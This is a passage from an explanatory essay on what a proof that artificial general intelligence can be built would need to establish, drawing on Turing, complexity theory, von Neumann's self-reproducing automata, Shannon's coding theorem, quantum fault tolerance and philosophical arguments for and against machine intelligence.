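# What a theoretical proof that artificial general intelligence can be built would have to show

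## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a built system with general intelligence at about the human level or above. General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across a very wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Humans have it, so the laws of physics allow it, but engineers can't work out how to build it from that fact alone. A useful theorem would state that a specific method, given specific amounts of data and computation, produces AGI. Nobody has proved such a theorem. Working out what the proof would have to contain, and how close existing results come to it, takes both computer science and philosophy.

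In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the imitation game, a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of picking correctly after five minutes. He thought they would need to store about 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes.

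Turing's figures for the storage and labour needed to program a machine to play the imitation game both rest on a guess, which starts from a very loose estimate of the brain's storage capacity. Estimates at the time ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. Turing leaned towards the low end, supposed that most of the capacity holds visual impressions, and would have been surprised if the game took more than 10⁹. For scale, Turing put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹, and the Manchester computer of the day held about 174,000. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and reckoned that sixty people working for fifty years might finish the job "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". That labour figure is roughly 10⁹ digits divided by Turing's daily output, so it is no more reliable than the storage guess.

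Turing wanted a quicker method and proposed to program the mind of a child, then educate it. An experimenter would teach one "child machine", see how well it learned, and try another. This resembles evolution, with the experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection. Nearly all of this is guesswork, and Turing was open about that. He called it a "hope" that a child's brain contains little mechanism and would be easy to program, and he assumed that the machine would need about as much teaching as a human child. He had taught a machine a few things in a small experiment, but did not consider it a success. His one real argument is that a pupil who receives only rewards and punishments can get no more information than the number of them, so the teacher needs another channel, such as a language.

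Turing admitted he had no very convincing positive arguments. He thought the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and running the test.

Later claims were worded more strongly. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for a two-month study by ten people, based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". They thought the main obstacle was a shortage of good programs, more than limited machine capacity.

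Newell and Simon (1975), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, claimed that a "physical symbol system" has the "necessary and sufficient means" for general intelligent action. A physical symbol system is a machine that stores patterns, combines them into larger structures, and runs processes that create, change, copy and destroy those structures. Any general-purpose computer comes close to meeting this definition. "Sufficient" here means that any such system, if large enough, "can be organized further" to show general intelligence, though Newell and Simon did not say how to organise it. They called the hypothesis an empirical generalisation "and not a theorem", and knew of no way to derive it by logic alone.

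### The form of a sufficiency statement

A claim of this kind becomes definite enough to prove, or to refute, once it has six parts. Algorithm A, given data D and computation C, produces with probability at least 1 − δ a system that scores at least θ on a task class T. In symbols:

Pr[ score on T of A(D, C) ≥ θ ] ≥ 1 − δ

Each letter blocks a way of making the claim true too cheaply.

- A is the algorithm, the exact procedure that turns data and computation into the finished system. Without it, the claim is only that some procedure or other would work, which is about where the Dartmouth conjecture stands.
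- D is the data: how much of it, of what kind, and from what distribution (the pattern of probabilities with which situations occur). If D may be anything at all, it may include the finished program of an AGI, and A need only copy it. It may also be more experience than the world contains.
- C is the computation, in steps and in memory. Its absence does the most damage, as the lookup table below makes plain.
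- δ is the chance of failure that the claim tolerates. Learning algorithms often work from random examples, and an unlucky draw can spoil the result. A claim with no δ may mean only that success has some chance, and coin flips have some chance too. If any program of a billion binary digits can pass Turing's test, then a billion coin flips will produce it with probability at least 1 in 2 to the power of a billion.
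- θ is the pass mark. Every system scores something.
- T is the class of tasks, together with a rule for scoring them. A pocket calculator meets a very high θ if T is arithmetic, so the "general" in general intelligence has to come in here.

The argument about C comes from *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011). People judge whether they are talking to a mind after a limited exchange, for which 10²⁰ binary digits is a generous limit. A table could list every possible conversation up to that length and what a given person would say next in each. A machine that looked up its replies in this table would pass the test. Because the table is finite, a program that does this exists in the mathematical sense, but the table would have something like 2 to the power 10²⁰ entries, far too many to fit in the observable universe. Showing that a program exists therefore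 proves very little if C is dropped.

Turing's specification does fairly well by this standard. It has a task class (five minutes of typed conversation), a pass mark (the interrogator errs at least 30 per cent of the time), a figure for memory and a rough idea of the data. It lacks A and any argument that the rest would be enough. Newell and Simon named a class of machines and set the scope of human action as the target, but did not specify the size or organisation.

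A sufficiency statement does not imply that its recipe is the only one. People can also support it without a proof, by running the recipe and testing the result, if C is small enough to make this practical.

### Five senses of "possible"

"AGI is possible" can mean at least five things, and arguments about it often shift between these meanings. A delivery problem helps distinguish them. A driver has thirty parcels for thirty addresses and wants the shortest round trip.

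The weakest claim is that artificial general intelligence is logically possible, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as consistency with the laws of logic. A shortest round trip is logically possible, but a round trip shorter than every round trip is not, because it would have to be shorter than itself.

To be physically possible, something must also obey the laws of nature. A driver who had to cover forty kilometres in a ten-thousandth of a second would need to travel faster than light, which no van could do. In *Constructor theory* (2013), the physicist David Deutsch aims to rebuild all of fundamental physics around this idea by expressing every theory as a division between transformations that something can cause and transformations that nothing can. "Possible in principle" means that neither logic nor physics forbids the thing, however many resources it would take.

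A problem is computable if some algorithm solves it given enough time and memory. An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a person or machine can follow without using judgement. The driver's problem is computable because an algorithm can list every possible order of the thirty addresses, add up the distances for each, and keep the order with the smallest total. It hardly matters which computer runs the algorithm. Turing called digital computers "universal" because any one of them, with enough storage and speed and the right program, can mimic any machine that moves in definite steps from one state to the next. The remaining problem is to find the right program, and universality doesn't help with that.

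Something can be computable but physically impossible to compute, because "enough time and memory" may be more than the universe contains. The lookup table, for example, is computable, but nobody could ever store it.

### What the driver can afford

Feasible means achievable with resources that people could assemble. Whether the driver's problem is feasible depends on how fast the work grows as addresses are added. Listing every order takes up to n! steps for n addresses (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* credits Richard Bellman with a better method in 1962, which solves small parts of the problem, stores the answers and reuses them. The work in this method grows as 2ⁿ × n². The table treats these formulas as exact step counts and assumes a computer that performs a billion steps a second. The n³ column is for comparison, as nobody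 has found a method that fast for this problem.

| Addresses | n³ steps | 2ⁿ × n² steps | n! steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 0.1 milliseconds | 4 milliseconds |
| 20 | 8 microseconds | 0.4 seconds | 77 years |
| 30 | 27 microseconds | 16 minutes | 8 × 10¹⁵ years |
| 60 | 0.2 milliseconds | 130,000 years | 3 × 10⁶⁵ years |

Growth like n³, with a fixed power, is polynomial. Growth like 2ⁿ, with n in the exponent, is exponential, and n! grows even faster. If the number of steps grows like n³, a computer a thousand times faster can handle ten times as many addresses in the same time. If it grows like 2ⁿ × n², the faster computer can handle fewer than ten additional addresses. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time. Tractable problems are usually the ones that are feasible to solve in practice, but there are exceptions in both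 directions. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but too slow to use, and Bellman's method is exponential but works well for thirty parcels.

The driver's problem probably has no polynomial algorithm, because it is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, however hard the solution is to find. "Is there a round trip under 100 kilometres?" is in NP because a computer can check a proposed route by adding up the distances. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it quickly, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for all of them. Most theorists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial algorithm, but no one has proved it.

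NP-hardness concerns only methods that must be right on every instance, including the hardest. Some NP-hard problems have algorithms that run quickly on average, or on most of the cases people care about, and some have fast algorithms that get within a fixed factor of the best answer. For example, finding a fairly short route that visits every stop in an ordinary town is much easier than finding the shortest such route on every possible map.

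Because a lookup table could pass Turing's test, no one can show that the task is uncomputable. A sceptic could still claim that any program that passes must use resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, so that no program is much better than the table. Aaronson raises this as a speculation, sees no compelling evidence for it, and doubts that present mathematics could prove it even if it were true.

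### Knowing how

The last claim is that people know how to build the system and can do so. Bellman's method would have worked just as well in 1950, but no driver could have used it then because no one had thought of it. The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to Aaronson that there might always be a similar problem with machine intelligence, because an efficient program that passes the test exists but takes exponential resources to find. AGI would then be feasible to run but not to build. A sufficiency statement addresses this worry only if C includes the resources needed to find the system as well as those needed to run it.

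Newell and Simon used chess to illustrate that knowing how to test a thing "does not mean that we know how to construct it". Anyone can recognise checkmate, but no one has a procedure that simply generates winning moves.

Mathematicians draw a similar distinction between constructive and non-constructive proofs. A constructive proof that something exists gives a way to make it, while a non-constructive proof shows only that it must exist. The mathematician Hermann Weyl complained that non-constructive proofs "inform the world that a treasure exists without disclosing its location". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* gives the standard example, a proof that there are two irrational numbers a and b such that aᵇ is rational. If √2 to the power √2 is rational, then a = b = √2 is such a pair. If it is irrational, then that number can be a and √2 can be b, because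 aᵇ is then √2 squared, which is 2. The proof shows that a pair exists but does not settle which pair it is.

A constructive proof can give a method that is impractical. Listing all the driver's routes is a constructive way to find the shortest one, but for thirty parcels it would take 8 × 10¹⁵ years. The lookup table is too big to store, and the argument for it also gives no way to fill in the entries, because no one has a rule for what the person would say next in each conversation.

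## How other fields have proved that something can be built

In other fields, too, people have known that something could exist before they knew how to make it. Mathematicians proved in advance that a machine could copy itself, that codes could carry messages through noise almost without error, and that quantum computers could work with faulty parts. The inventors of the aeroplane relied on the example of birds, some arithmetic and many measurements, without a theorem of this kind.

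### A machine that copies itself

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. Living things clearly reproduce without losing complexity, but there is a plausible argument that machines can't. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, and a machine that builds another seems to need a full description of its product as well as rules for assembling it, so complexity should fall with each generation. Von Neumann (1966) pointed out in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* that nobody understood organisms well enough to learn from them how to avoid this loss, so he wanted a design in which he knew every part.

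Von Neumann's first version of a self-reproducing machine used about a dozen kinds of part, floating in unlimited supply in a large container. They included girders, a "muscle" that contracts, an organ that welds parts together and several that process signals. The choice of parts matters because the problem becomes trivial if they are as capable as whole organisms, while the designer gets stuck on questions of physics if they are single atoms. Von Neumann conceded that by assuming suitable parts he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half.

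The version he worked out in detail was more abstract. It used a cellular automaton, an infinite grid of cells that are each in one of a fixed number of states (29 in his design). At every step, each cell changes according to its own state and its neighbours' states. Von Neumann designed a pattern of cells, the universal constructor, that reads a description from a line of cells serving as a tape and builds whatever the description specifies. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) summarises this as (A, d_X) → X, where machine A builds machine X from the description d_X.

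If the tape describes the constructor itself, the constructor builds a second constructor, but the new one has no tape. Describing the tape on the tape doesn't help, because the description would have to contain itself. Von Neumann solved this by using the tape twice. The machine first follows it as instructions, then copies it symbol by symbol without interpreting it, and gives the copy to the new machine. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways.

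This is a constructive proof, and it answers the logical question completely. It does not cover energy or raw materials, and it assumes a grid that works without errors. Von Neumann dealt with errors in separate work. *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* describes one of his schemes, which combines three unreliable networks with comparing devices to make a larger, more reliable network that performs the same function.

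Von Neumann left the manuscript unfinished, and his colleague Arthur Burks corrected its errors, completed the design and published it in 1966. Programmers later ran it in software, though *Self-Replicating Strands that Self-Assemble into User-Specified Meshes* estimates that making one copy would take many weeks on a modern computer. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), Codd cut the 29 states to 8, and Langton dropped the requirement that the machine be able to build other things, which let him make a self-copying loop of only 86 cells. Nobody has yet built a physical machine that makes a complete copy of itself from raw materials.

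### Good codes that nobody could use

Claude Shannon's coding theorem of 1948 shows that every noisy channel, such as a radio link, has a capacity, and that at any speed below it the error rate can be as low as the sender likes. Repeating everything also reduces errors, but each repetition slows the message down, so getting nearly perfect accuracy that way would mean a speed of nearly zero. For the standard model of radio noise, the capacity is W log₂(1 + SNR) bits per second, where W is the bandwidth in hertz and SNR is the ratio of signal power to noise power. With a bandwidth of one million hertz and a signal 15 times as powerful as the noise, the capacity is four million bits per second.

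A code assigns a long string of symbols to each possible message. Shannon picked the strings at random and calculated the chance of error averaged over all the codes he might have picked. When the transmission rate is below the channel's capacity, this average falls towards zero as the strings get longer. Some code must do at least as well as the average, so good codes exist. A long code picked at random will very probably be good.

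Such a code can be hard to use. *Channel Coding* (Costello and Forney, 2006) explains that the obvious way to decode a message of k bits is to compare the received signal with all 2ᵏ possibilities. For a message of 100 bits, this takes about 4 × 10¹³ years at a billion comparisons a second.

Engineers needed about half a century to find practical codes that came close to capacity, but they could use the theorem to measure how far they had to go. Sending uncoded bits with an error rate of 1 in 100,000 took about six times as much power as Shannon's limit. For the first couple of decades, most theorists used algebra to make the strings in a code as different from one another as possible, which turned out to be the wrong approach. One reason was that the usual decoders rounded each received symbol to a 0 or a 1 before doing anything else, which typically wasted more than a third of the signal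 power. Turbo codes and low-density parity-check codes, which finally came close to the limit in the 1990s, descend from Shannon's random approach.

Arıkan (2008), in *Channel polarization*, then gave a recipe with a proof. Suppose a channel loses half of the bits sent through it, and the receiver can tell which are missing. To send two bits, a and b, the sender transmits a + b (0 if they match, 1 if they differ) and then b. The receiver can work out a only if both transmitted bits arrive, which fails three-quarters of the time. But a receiver who already knows a can get b from either transmitted bit, which fails only a quarter of the time. This step turns two equal channels into a worse one and a better one. Repeating it on longer blocks makes nearly every channel either almost perfect or almost useless, and the share of almost perfect ones approaches the original channel's capacity. The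 sender puts the message on those and fills the rest with bits that the receiver knows in advance.

Encoding and decoding a block of N symbols takes on the order of N log N steps. Arıkan had an efficient way to identify the good channels only for cases like this example, where symbols go missing. *Performance and Construction of Polar Codes on Symmetric Binary-Input Memoryless Channels* (Mori, 2009) extended it to the other symmetric channels with two input symbols, 61 years after Shannon's theorem.

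Shannon's method of averaging over random codes is unlikely to work for AGI. It works for codes because most long codes are good, whereas a random program will almost certainly do nothing of interest.

### Quantum computers made of faulty parts

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1, and for some problems it seems to need far fewer steps than an ordinary computer. Qubits are very fragile. In the mid-1990s some scientists argued that long quantum computations were hopeless, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state as a backup and because errors can be of any size. Error-correcting codes solved both problems by spreading one qubit's information over several physical qubits. Measurements can then locate an error without revealing the stored information, and they turn an error of any size into one of a few standard errors that the computer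 can undo.

The correcting operations can go wrong too, so it isn't obvious that correction helps. Gottesman, in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation*, gives a simple version of the argument that it does. Suppose each operation fails with probability p, and the code can repair one error at a time. A protected operation then fails only if two errors coincide, which has probability of about Cp², where C counts the pairs of places where this can happen. That is an improvement if p is less than 1/C, which is the threshold. Encoding each physical qubit again in the same way squares the benefit, and after k levels the error rate is

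p_k = p_T (p / p_T)^(2ᵏ), with p_T = 1/C.

If C is 10,000, an operation that fails once in 100,000 tries will fail once in a million after one level of correction, once in 100 million after two and once in a trillion after three. With a seven-qubit code, this takes 7, 49 and 343 qubits for each protected qubit, not counting helper qubits. An operation that starts at 2 failures in 10,000 is above the threshold, so three levels of correction raise its failure rate to about 1 in 40.

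Three groups proved the threshold theorem independently in 1996 and 1997, according to *Resource optimization for fault-tolerant quantum computing* (2014). The overhead grows as a power of the logarithm of the computation's length, so a much longer computation needs only slightly more protection. But the overhead can start high, and Gottesman warns that each protected qubit may need 1,000 physical qubits or more. *Fault-tolerant quantum computation with constant overhead for general noise* (2025) proves that for large computations the ratio of physical to protected qubits can be any fixed number above one, if the error rate is low enough.

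The theorem depends on assumptions about the noise. In *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error Rate*, Aharonov and Ben-Or assumed that errors at different places and times are independent, or that any correlation between them fades exponentially with distance and time. Their threshold was about one error in a million operations. Many later calculations also assume that any two qubits can interact, that ordinary computers can process the measurements quickly and that fresh qubits are plentiful. Gottesman knew of no machine that met all of these conditions. None of them is strictly necessary, but dropping one usually lowers the threshold. Simulations often give thresholds ten times higher than the proofs do, and the true value is probably in between.

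The first clear demonstration of error correction below threshold came about 27 years after the theorem. Google Quantum AI (2024), in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, stored a protected qubit in codes of three sizes, and each increase in size cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14. The largest code used 101 qubits and failed in 0.143 per cent of correction cycles. The team also ran a simpler code that guards against only one kind of error. Its error rate fell as the code grew, but levelled off at about 1 in 10¹⁰ per cycle, because roughly once an hour something the team could not identify disturbed about 30 neighbouring qubits together. Such bursts cast doubt on the assumption that errors are nearly independent.

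Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, did much better with trapped ions at Quantinuum. Each increase in code size cut errors about twelvefold. With 73 qubits, the error rate was around 5 per million cycles, although this figure rests on only three failures in 29,000 runs. They also ran protected operations on pairs of qubits, at less than a tenth of the unprotected error rate. General computation also needs specially prepared "magic states". In October 2026 Rosenfeld and Gidney, in *Bringing the magic*, announced that a method for making them works on Google's hardware. Kitson (2026), in *Google improves reliability of quantum computers with more efficient technique*, put the reduction in errors at roughly 40-fold. Nobody has yet combined all the pieces in a large machine.

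### Birds and aeroplanes

Birds prove that something heavier than air can fly, but they left open whether any engine could lift a person. The heaviest living birds that fly weigh about 20 kilograms, while the Wright brothers' 1903 Flyer weighed roughly 340 kilograms with its pilot. Scaling up a bird without changing its shape increases its weight faster than its wing area, so it has to fly faster to stay up and needs more power per kilogram. At the Flyer's weight, it would need about 1.6 times as much power per kilogram as the 20-kilogram bird. Birds also suggested the wrong design, since a flapping wing has to hold the bird up and push it forward at once.

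In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley designed an aircraft with a fixed wing for lift and a separate source of thrust. This reduced the problem to arithmetic. In steady level flight, lift equals weight, thrust equals drag, and the power needed is drag times speed. If the drag on the Wrights' Flyer was a seventh of its weight and it moved through the air at 14 metres per second, it needed about 9 horsepower, or 12 if the propellers wasted a quarter of the engine's output. Its engine produced about 12.

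None of this was a theorem. The formula for lift contained a constant that came from experiments, and the accepted value was about 50 per cent too high. When the Wrights' 1901 glider produced far less lift than they had calculated, they built a wind tunnel, tested some 200 small wing shapes and worked from their own measurements. Mathematicians were only beginning to derive lift from the physics of fluids, and the Wrights did not use that work. The power calculation also left out control. The German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal had enough lift, but died in 1896 when he lost control of his glider. The first powered flight came 104 years after Cayley's drawing.

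### What general intelligence lacks

These cases share four ingredients, though their quality varies. "Margin for error" here means how far the parts can fall short before the whole fails.

| | Exact target | Model of the parts | Resource bound | Margin for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying machine | A second machine with its own tape | 29 cell states and the rule for changing them | A finite pattern and a finite number of steps | None, since the grid never errs |
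| Codes | Any chosen error rate, at any speed below capacity | The statistics of the noise | N log N steps for polar codes; nothing practical in 1948 | Any noise that leaves capacity above the chosen speed |
| Quantum computer | The right output with a chosen probability | Operations with nearly independent errors | Overhead that grows very slowly | Any error rate below the threshold |
| Aeroplane | Lift equal to weight, thrust equal to drag | Measured lift and drag | Engine power per kilogram | Spare horsepower |

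General intelligence has no agreed target that is exact enough for a proof. Turing's imitation game is exact enough, but its five minutes of conversation test only a small part of what people mean by general intelligence.

Engineers know exactly what each operation in a computer does, far better than the Wrights understood how air behaves. But they cannot calculate from those operations how well the finished system will handle an unfamiliar task. Shannon could make a similar calculation because he had a statistical model of the noise. For AGI, the equivalent would be a model of the world that the tasks come from, and nobody has one that is both realistic and simple enough to prove things about.

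Without that calculation there is no useful resource bound either, only absurdly large ones like the size of the lookup table.

The missing margin for error matters most in long tasks. If a system gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, its errors are independent and it corrects none of them, it will finish a task of 100 steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. If it can catch and repair its own mistakes, it may do far better, as quantum computers do, and there might be a level of accuracy above which it could keep going indefinitely. To prove that, someone would need a reason to think that its mistakes are nearly independent, but a system that has misunderstood something will probably repeat the mistake when it checks its work.

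## What the existence of humans proves

The best-known argument that AGI is possible needs no theory of intelligence. People have general intelligence and people consist of matter, so matter can have general intelligence, and engineers should be able to build something that does. Spelled out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Humans have general intelligence.
2. Humans are physical systems.
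3. A computer can reproduce the relevant behaviour of such systems closely enough.
4. People can find a program that does this.
5. The program runs on resources that people can obtain.

If all five claims are true, people can build AGI. The existence of humans is direct evidence for the first two. The other claims need separate support, because a brain is not a computer program, nobody designed it, and it doesn't run on hardware anyone can buy.

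### How general humans are

Some researchers reject the premise that humans have general intelligence. In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. People fail this test because software can learn tasks that they can't, such as estimating someone's age or telling whether they smoke from a picture of the retina, and recovering a password from the sound of typing. People also struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads or to picture four dimensions.

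Yampolskiy borrows a more elaborate example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and the brain's visual area mostly combines signals from neighbouring points in the image. Suppose a surgeon cut an infant's optic nerve and inserted a device that shuffled the fibres into a fixed random order. All the information would still reach the brain, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Nobody has tried this, but his prediction is plausible. A program without the brain's fixed wiring could work out which fibres carry signals from neighbouring points, because those points usually have similar brightness.

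These examples show that human learning is specialised, but they barely weaken the argument. General intelligence, as defined here, requires the ability to do a very wide range of tasks, not every possible task. People have learned to fly aeroplanes and do quantum physics, which none of their distant ancestors did. Anyone who prefers Yampolskiy's stricter definition can replace "general" with "human-level" in the first premise, and Yampolskiy agrees that a machine limited to human tasks and human ability would be human-level AI.

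The existence of humans is not evidence that a machine could learn everything learnable. No individual human is evidence that a machine could match the best specialists in every field, since nobody is an expert in all of them.

### Minds made of matter

The University of Liverpool's *Brief Introduction to the Philosophy of AI* treats the question of whether an intelligent machine could exist at all as almost too easy. If materialism is true, meaning that everything about people is physical, then people already are intelligent machines with molecular parts. Strokes and drugs can change how people think, which is good evidence that the brain does the thinking. Someone who believes that an immaterial soul does part of the thinking will reject materialism, so the argument won't persuade them.

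For everyone else, the first two premises establish that the laws of physics allow a 1.4-kilogram object to have human-level intelligence. People produce new brains by having children, but they do so without understanding how brains work. It also doesn't follow from the premises that anything very different from a brain could do the same job.

### Can a computer imitate any physical system?

In 1936 Turing and the logician Alonzo Church conjectured that one simple kind of machine, now called a universal Turing machine, can carry out every algorithm. Their conjecture doesn't settle whether a computer can do what a brain does, because a brain might not follow an algorithm.

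Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, turned the Church–Turing conjecture into a claim about physics: a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. This claim is now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. A simulation is perfect if preparing the system and the computer in corresponding ways, then measuring corresponding outputs, gives the same results with the same probabilities. For a system that behaves randomly, the computer only has to match the probabilities of the outcomes.

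Ordinary computers can't perfectly simulate the systems of classical physics. A classical object's position can vary continuously, so the object has more possible states than there are finite inputs to describe them, and a Turing machine can only approximate its motion. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that it could perfectly simulate every real finite system, as far as physicists understood the forces of nature. This computer can compute only the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine, but it can do some tasks faster.

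Deutsch presents the principle as an empirical claim, like the conservation of energy. Logic alone doesn't rule out a physical device that can do something no Turing machine can, such as deciding for every program whether it will ever stop. If the brain were such a device, the third premise could be false.

Deutsch applied the principle to AGI in an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012). He argued that AGI "must be possible" because some program can emulate anything a physical object does, in as much detail as anyone wants, given enough time and memory. A brain is a physical object, so some program can do what it does. Deutsch did not think this brought AGI any closer, and he thought nobody in 2012 was better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been.

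Deutsch wrote of the principle that he "proved it using the quantum theory of computation", in a passage quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. The computer scientist Michael Nielsen was more cautious in *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* (2015). He considered a version that allows small errors but requires the simulation to be efficient, and reported that nobody had deduced it from the laws of physics. One reason is that physicists don't know all the laws yet. They can't combine quantum mechanics with gravity, so they can't be sure that a computer could simulate an evaporating black hole. When Nielsen wrote, the physicist John Preskill and his collaborators had worked out efficient simulations of some simple quantum field theories, but not of the Standard Model, the best current theory of particles.

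Those gaps probably don't matter for brains. A brain is warm and wet, its parts move slowly compared with light, and its gravity is negligible, so established physics should cover it. A critic who thinks the principle doesn't apply to brains has to suppose that they depend on undiscovered physics. Deutsch notes that some people suppose this, but that he and most researchers in quantum computing find it implausible.

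The third premise is only about behaviour, so a well-known argument about understanding doesn't affect it. Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, recounts the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who knows no Chinese but sits in a room with an English rulebook for handling Chinese symbols. By following the rules, the man writes answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Even if that is right, he assumes in the story that a program can give the right answers, and AGI as defined here requires only that.

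According to Pinker's *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005), the philosopher Jerry Fodor claimed that Turing machines can't duplicate people's ability to infer the best explanation for what they observe. But if the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle holds for brains, a computer that simulated a brain closely enough would have that ability too.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher John Lucas tried to prove that no machine can match a human mind, using a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem is about formal systems, which are, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, roughly sets of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For any consistent system that can handle simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a formula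 that means, in effect, "This formula is unprovable in the system." If the system proved the formula, it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore can't prove it, which makes the formula true.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, applied this to machines:

1. A machine follows fixed rules, so the arithmetical truths it can produce are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a Gödel formula that it can't produce as true.
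3. A human can see that the formula is true.
4. The human can therefore do something that the machine can't. The same goes for every other machine, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Adding the missing formula to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the improved machine has a new Gödel formula. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* records that in 1990 Lucas described the argument as "a schema for constructing a disproof" rather than a single conclusive proof. Whenever someone proposes a particular machine as a model of the mind, the schema gives a method for finding the formula that machine misses.

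The physicist Roger Penrose developed a version about computations that never stop, which Bishop sets out in 16 steps. Suppose that program A contains every method mathematicians have for establishing that a computation never stops. Given two numbers, p and n, A stops only if it has established that computation number p never stops when its input is n. If p and n are the same number, A is a computation with a single input, so it appears somewhere in the list of all such computations, say at number k. When that input is k, A is checking its own computation, and it will stop only if it has established that it never stops. If A makes no mistakes, it must therefore run forever. Mathematicians can follow this reasoning, so they know something that A can't establish. Penrose concludes that A doesn't contain all their methods.

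The usual reply is that humans can't see as much as Lucas's argument requires. They can see that the Gödel formula is true *if* the machine is consistent, but a reasonably strong formal system can prove that conditional too. To conclude that the formula is true, a human would have to know that the machine is consistent, and a program that could do everything a mathematician does might be far too long and messy for anyone to check. Penrose needs a similar assumption, that A makes no mistakes and that mathematicians know this.

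Humans may not be consistent either. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in Gottlob Frege's logical foundation for arithmetic. According to the encyclopedia article *Penrose–Lucas argument*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued that people can believe false ideas, so human mathematical understanding need not be consistent. A machine that reasoned as people do could then be inconsistent too, in which case Gödel's theorem would not limit it. Penrose holds that mathematicians would eventually discover any error in their methods. Even if they would, their current methods could still contain errors, and a machine could revise its methods too.

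Most specialists seem unconvinced by Lucas and Penrose. The philosopher Panu Raatikainen lists Hilary Putnam, George Boolos, Martin Davis, Solomon Feferman and Stewart Shapiro among those who have found such arguments flawed. Gödel thought his theorems had some bearing on the question but, as the philosopher Peter Koellner points out, did not argue that they show the mind can't be mechanised.

Even a successful version of this argument would show only that for each machine there is some arithmetical truth that an ideal mathematician can recognise and the machine can't. Most people never recognise such truths and still have general intelligence, so the argument wouldn't rule out general intelligence in machines.

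### The argument from complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in their 2023 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is mathematically impossible. Rapaport (2023) lays out their reasoning in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*. They hold that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour. But the brain is a complex system, they argue, and nobody can build a predictive model of a complex system.

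Landgrebe and Smith give two technical reasons why complex systems are hard to predict. First, averaging over space and time loses information about them, so a modeller can't treat past behaviour as a fair sample of future behaviour. Second, their behaviour can depend on a long history instead of just the last step or two. In a conversation, for example, what someone says may depend on a remark made an hour ago. Landgrebe and Smith thought it impossible "to even begin to collect" enough data to train a network that could respond appropriately in any conversation, a claim that chatbots have since made very hard to defend.

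Rapaport mainly objects that Landgrebe and Smith's book moves from "nobody knows how" to "nobody ever could". They review the existing kinds of mathematical model and find them all inadequate. To prove impossibility, they would also have to rule out future kinds, as Turing did when he proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it stops. They offer no such proof. They accept that mathematicians will discover new kinds of model, but say that leading scientists have ruled out a big enough revolution, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. They also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. The comparison is weak because well-established laws of physics forbid perpetual motion, and nobody has identified a law that forbids AGI.

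Rapaport also denies that AGI needs a perfect emulation of a brain. People differ, so there is no standard brain to copy, and a machine would only have to fall somewhere within the human range. Human drivers don't have the reliability of a mathematical proof, which Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have. People get by with partial and often mistaken ideas of how a complicated world works, and Rapaport sees no reason why a machine couldn't do the same.

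This seems right, and it is enough to refute the claim of impossibility. But it doesn't prove the third premise, because an imperfect model still has to be good enough, and Rapaport doesn't say how small the gap between model and reality would need to be.

### The double pendulum

A simpler objection is that computers can't perfectly simulate even a double pendulum, which is just one pendulum hanging from the end of another, so they have no hope with a brain. The part about the pendulum is true. When a double pendulum swings hard, its motion is chaotic, which means that tiny differences in how it starts grow very quickly. Suppose that each arm is 20 centimetres long and that a small error in the angle grows tenfold every second. (The real rate depends on the pendulum's size and energy.) After t seconds,

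error = starting error × 10ᵗ.

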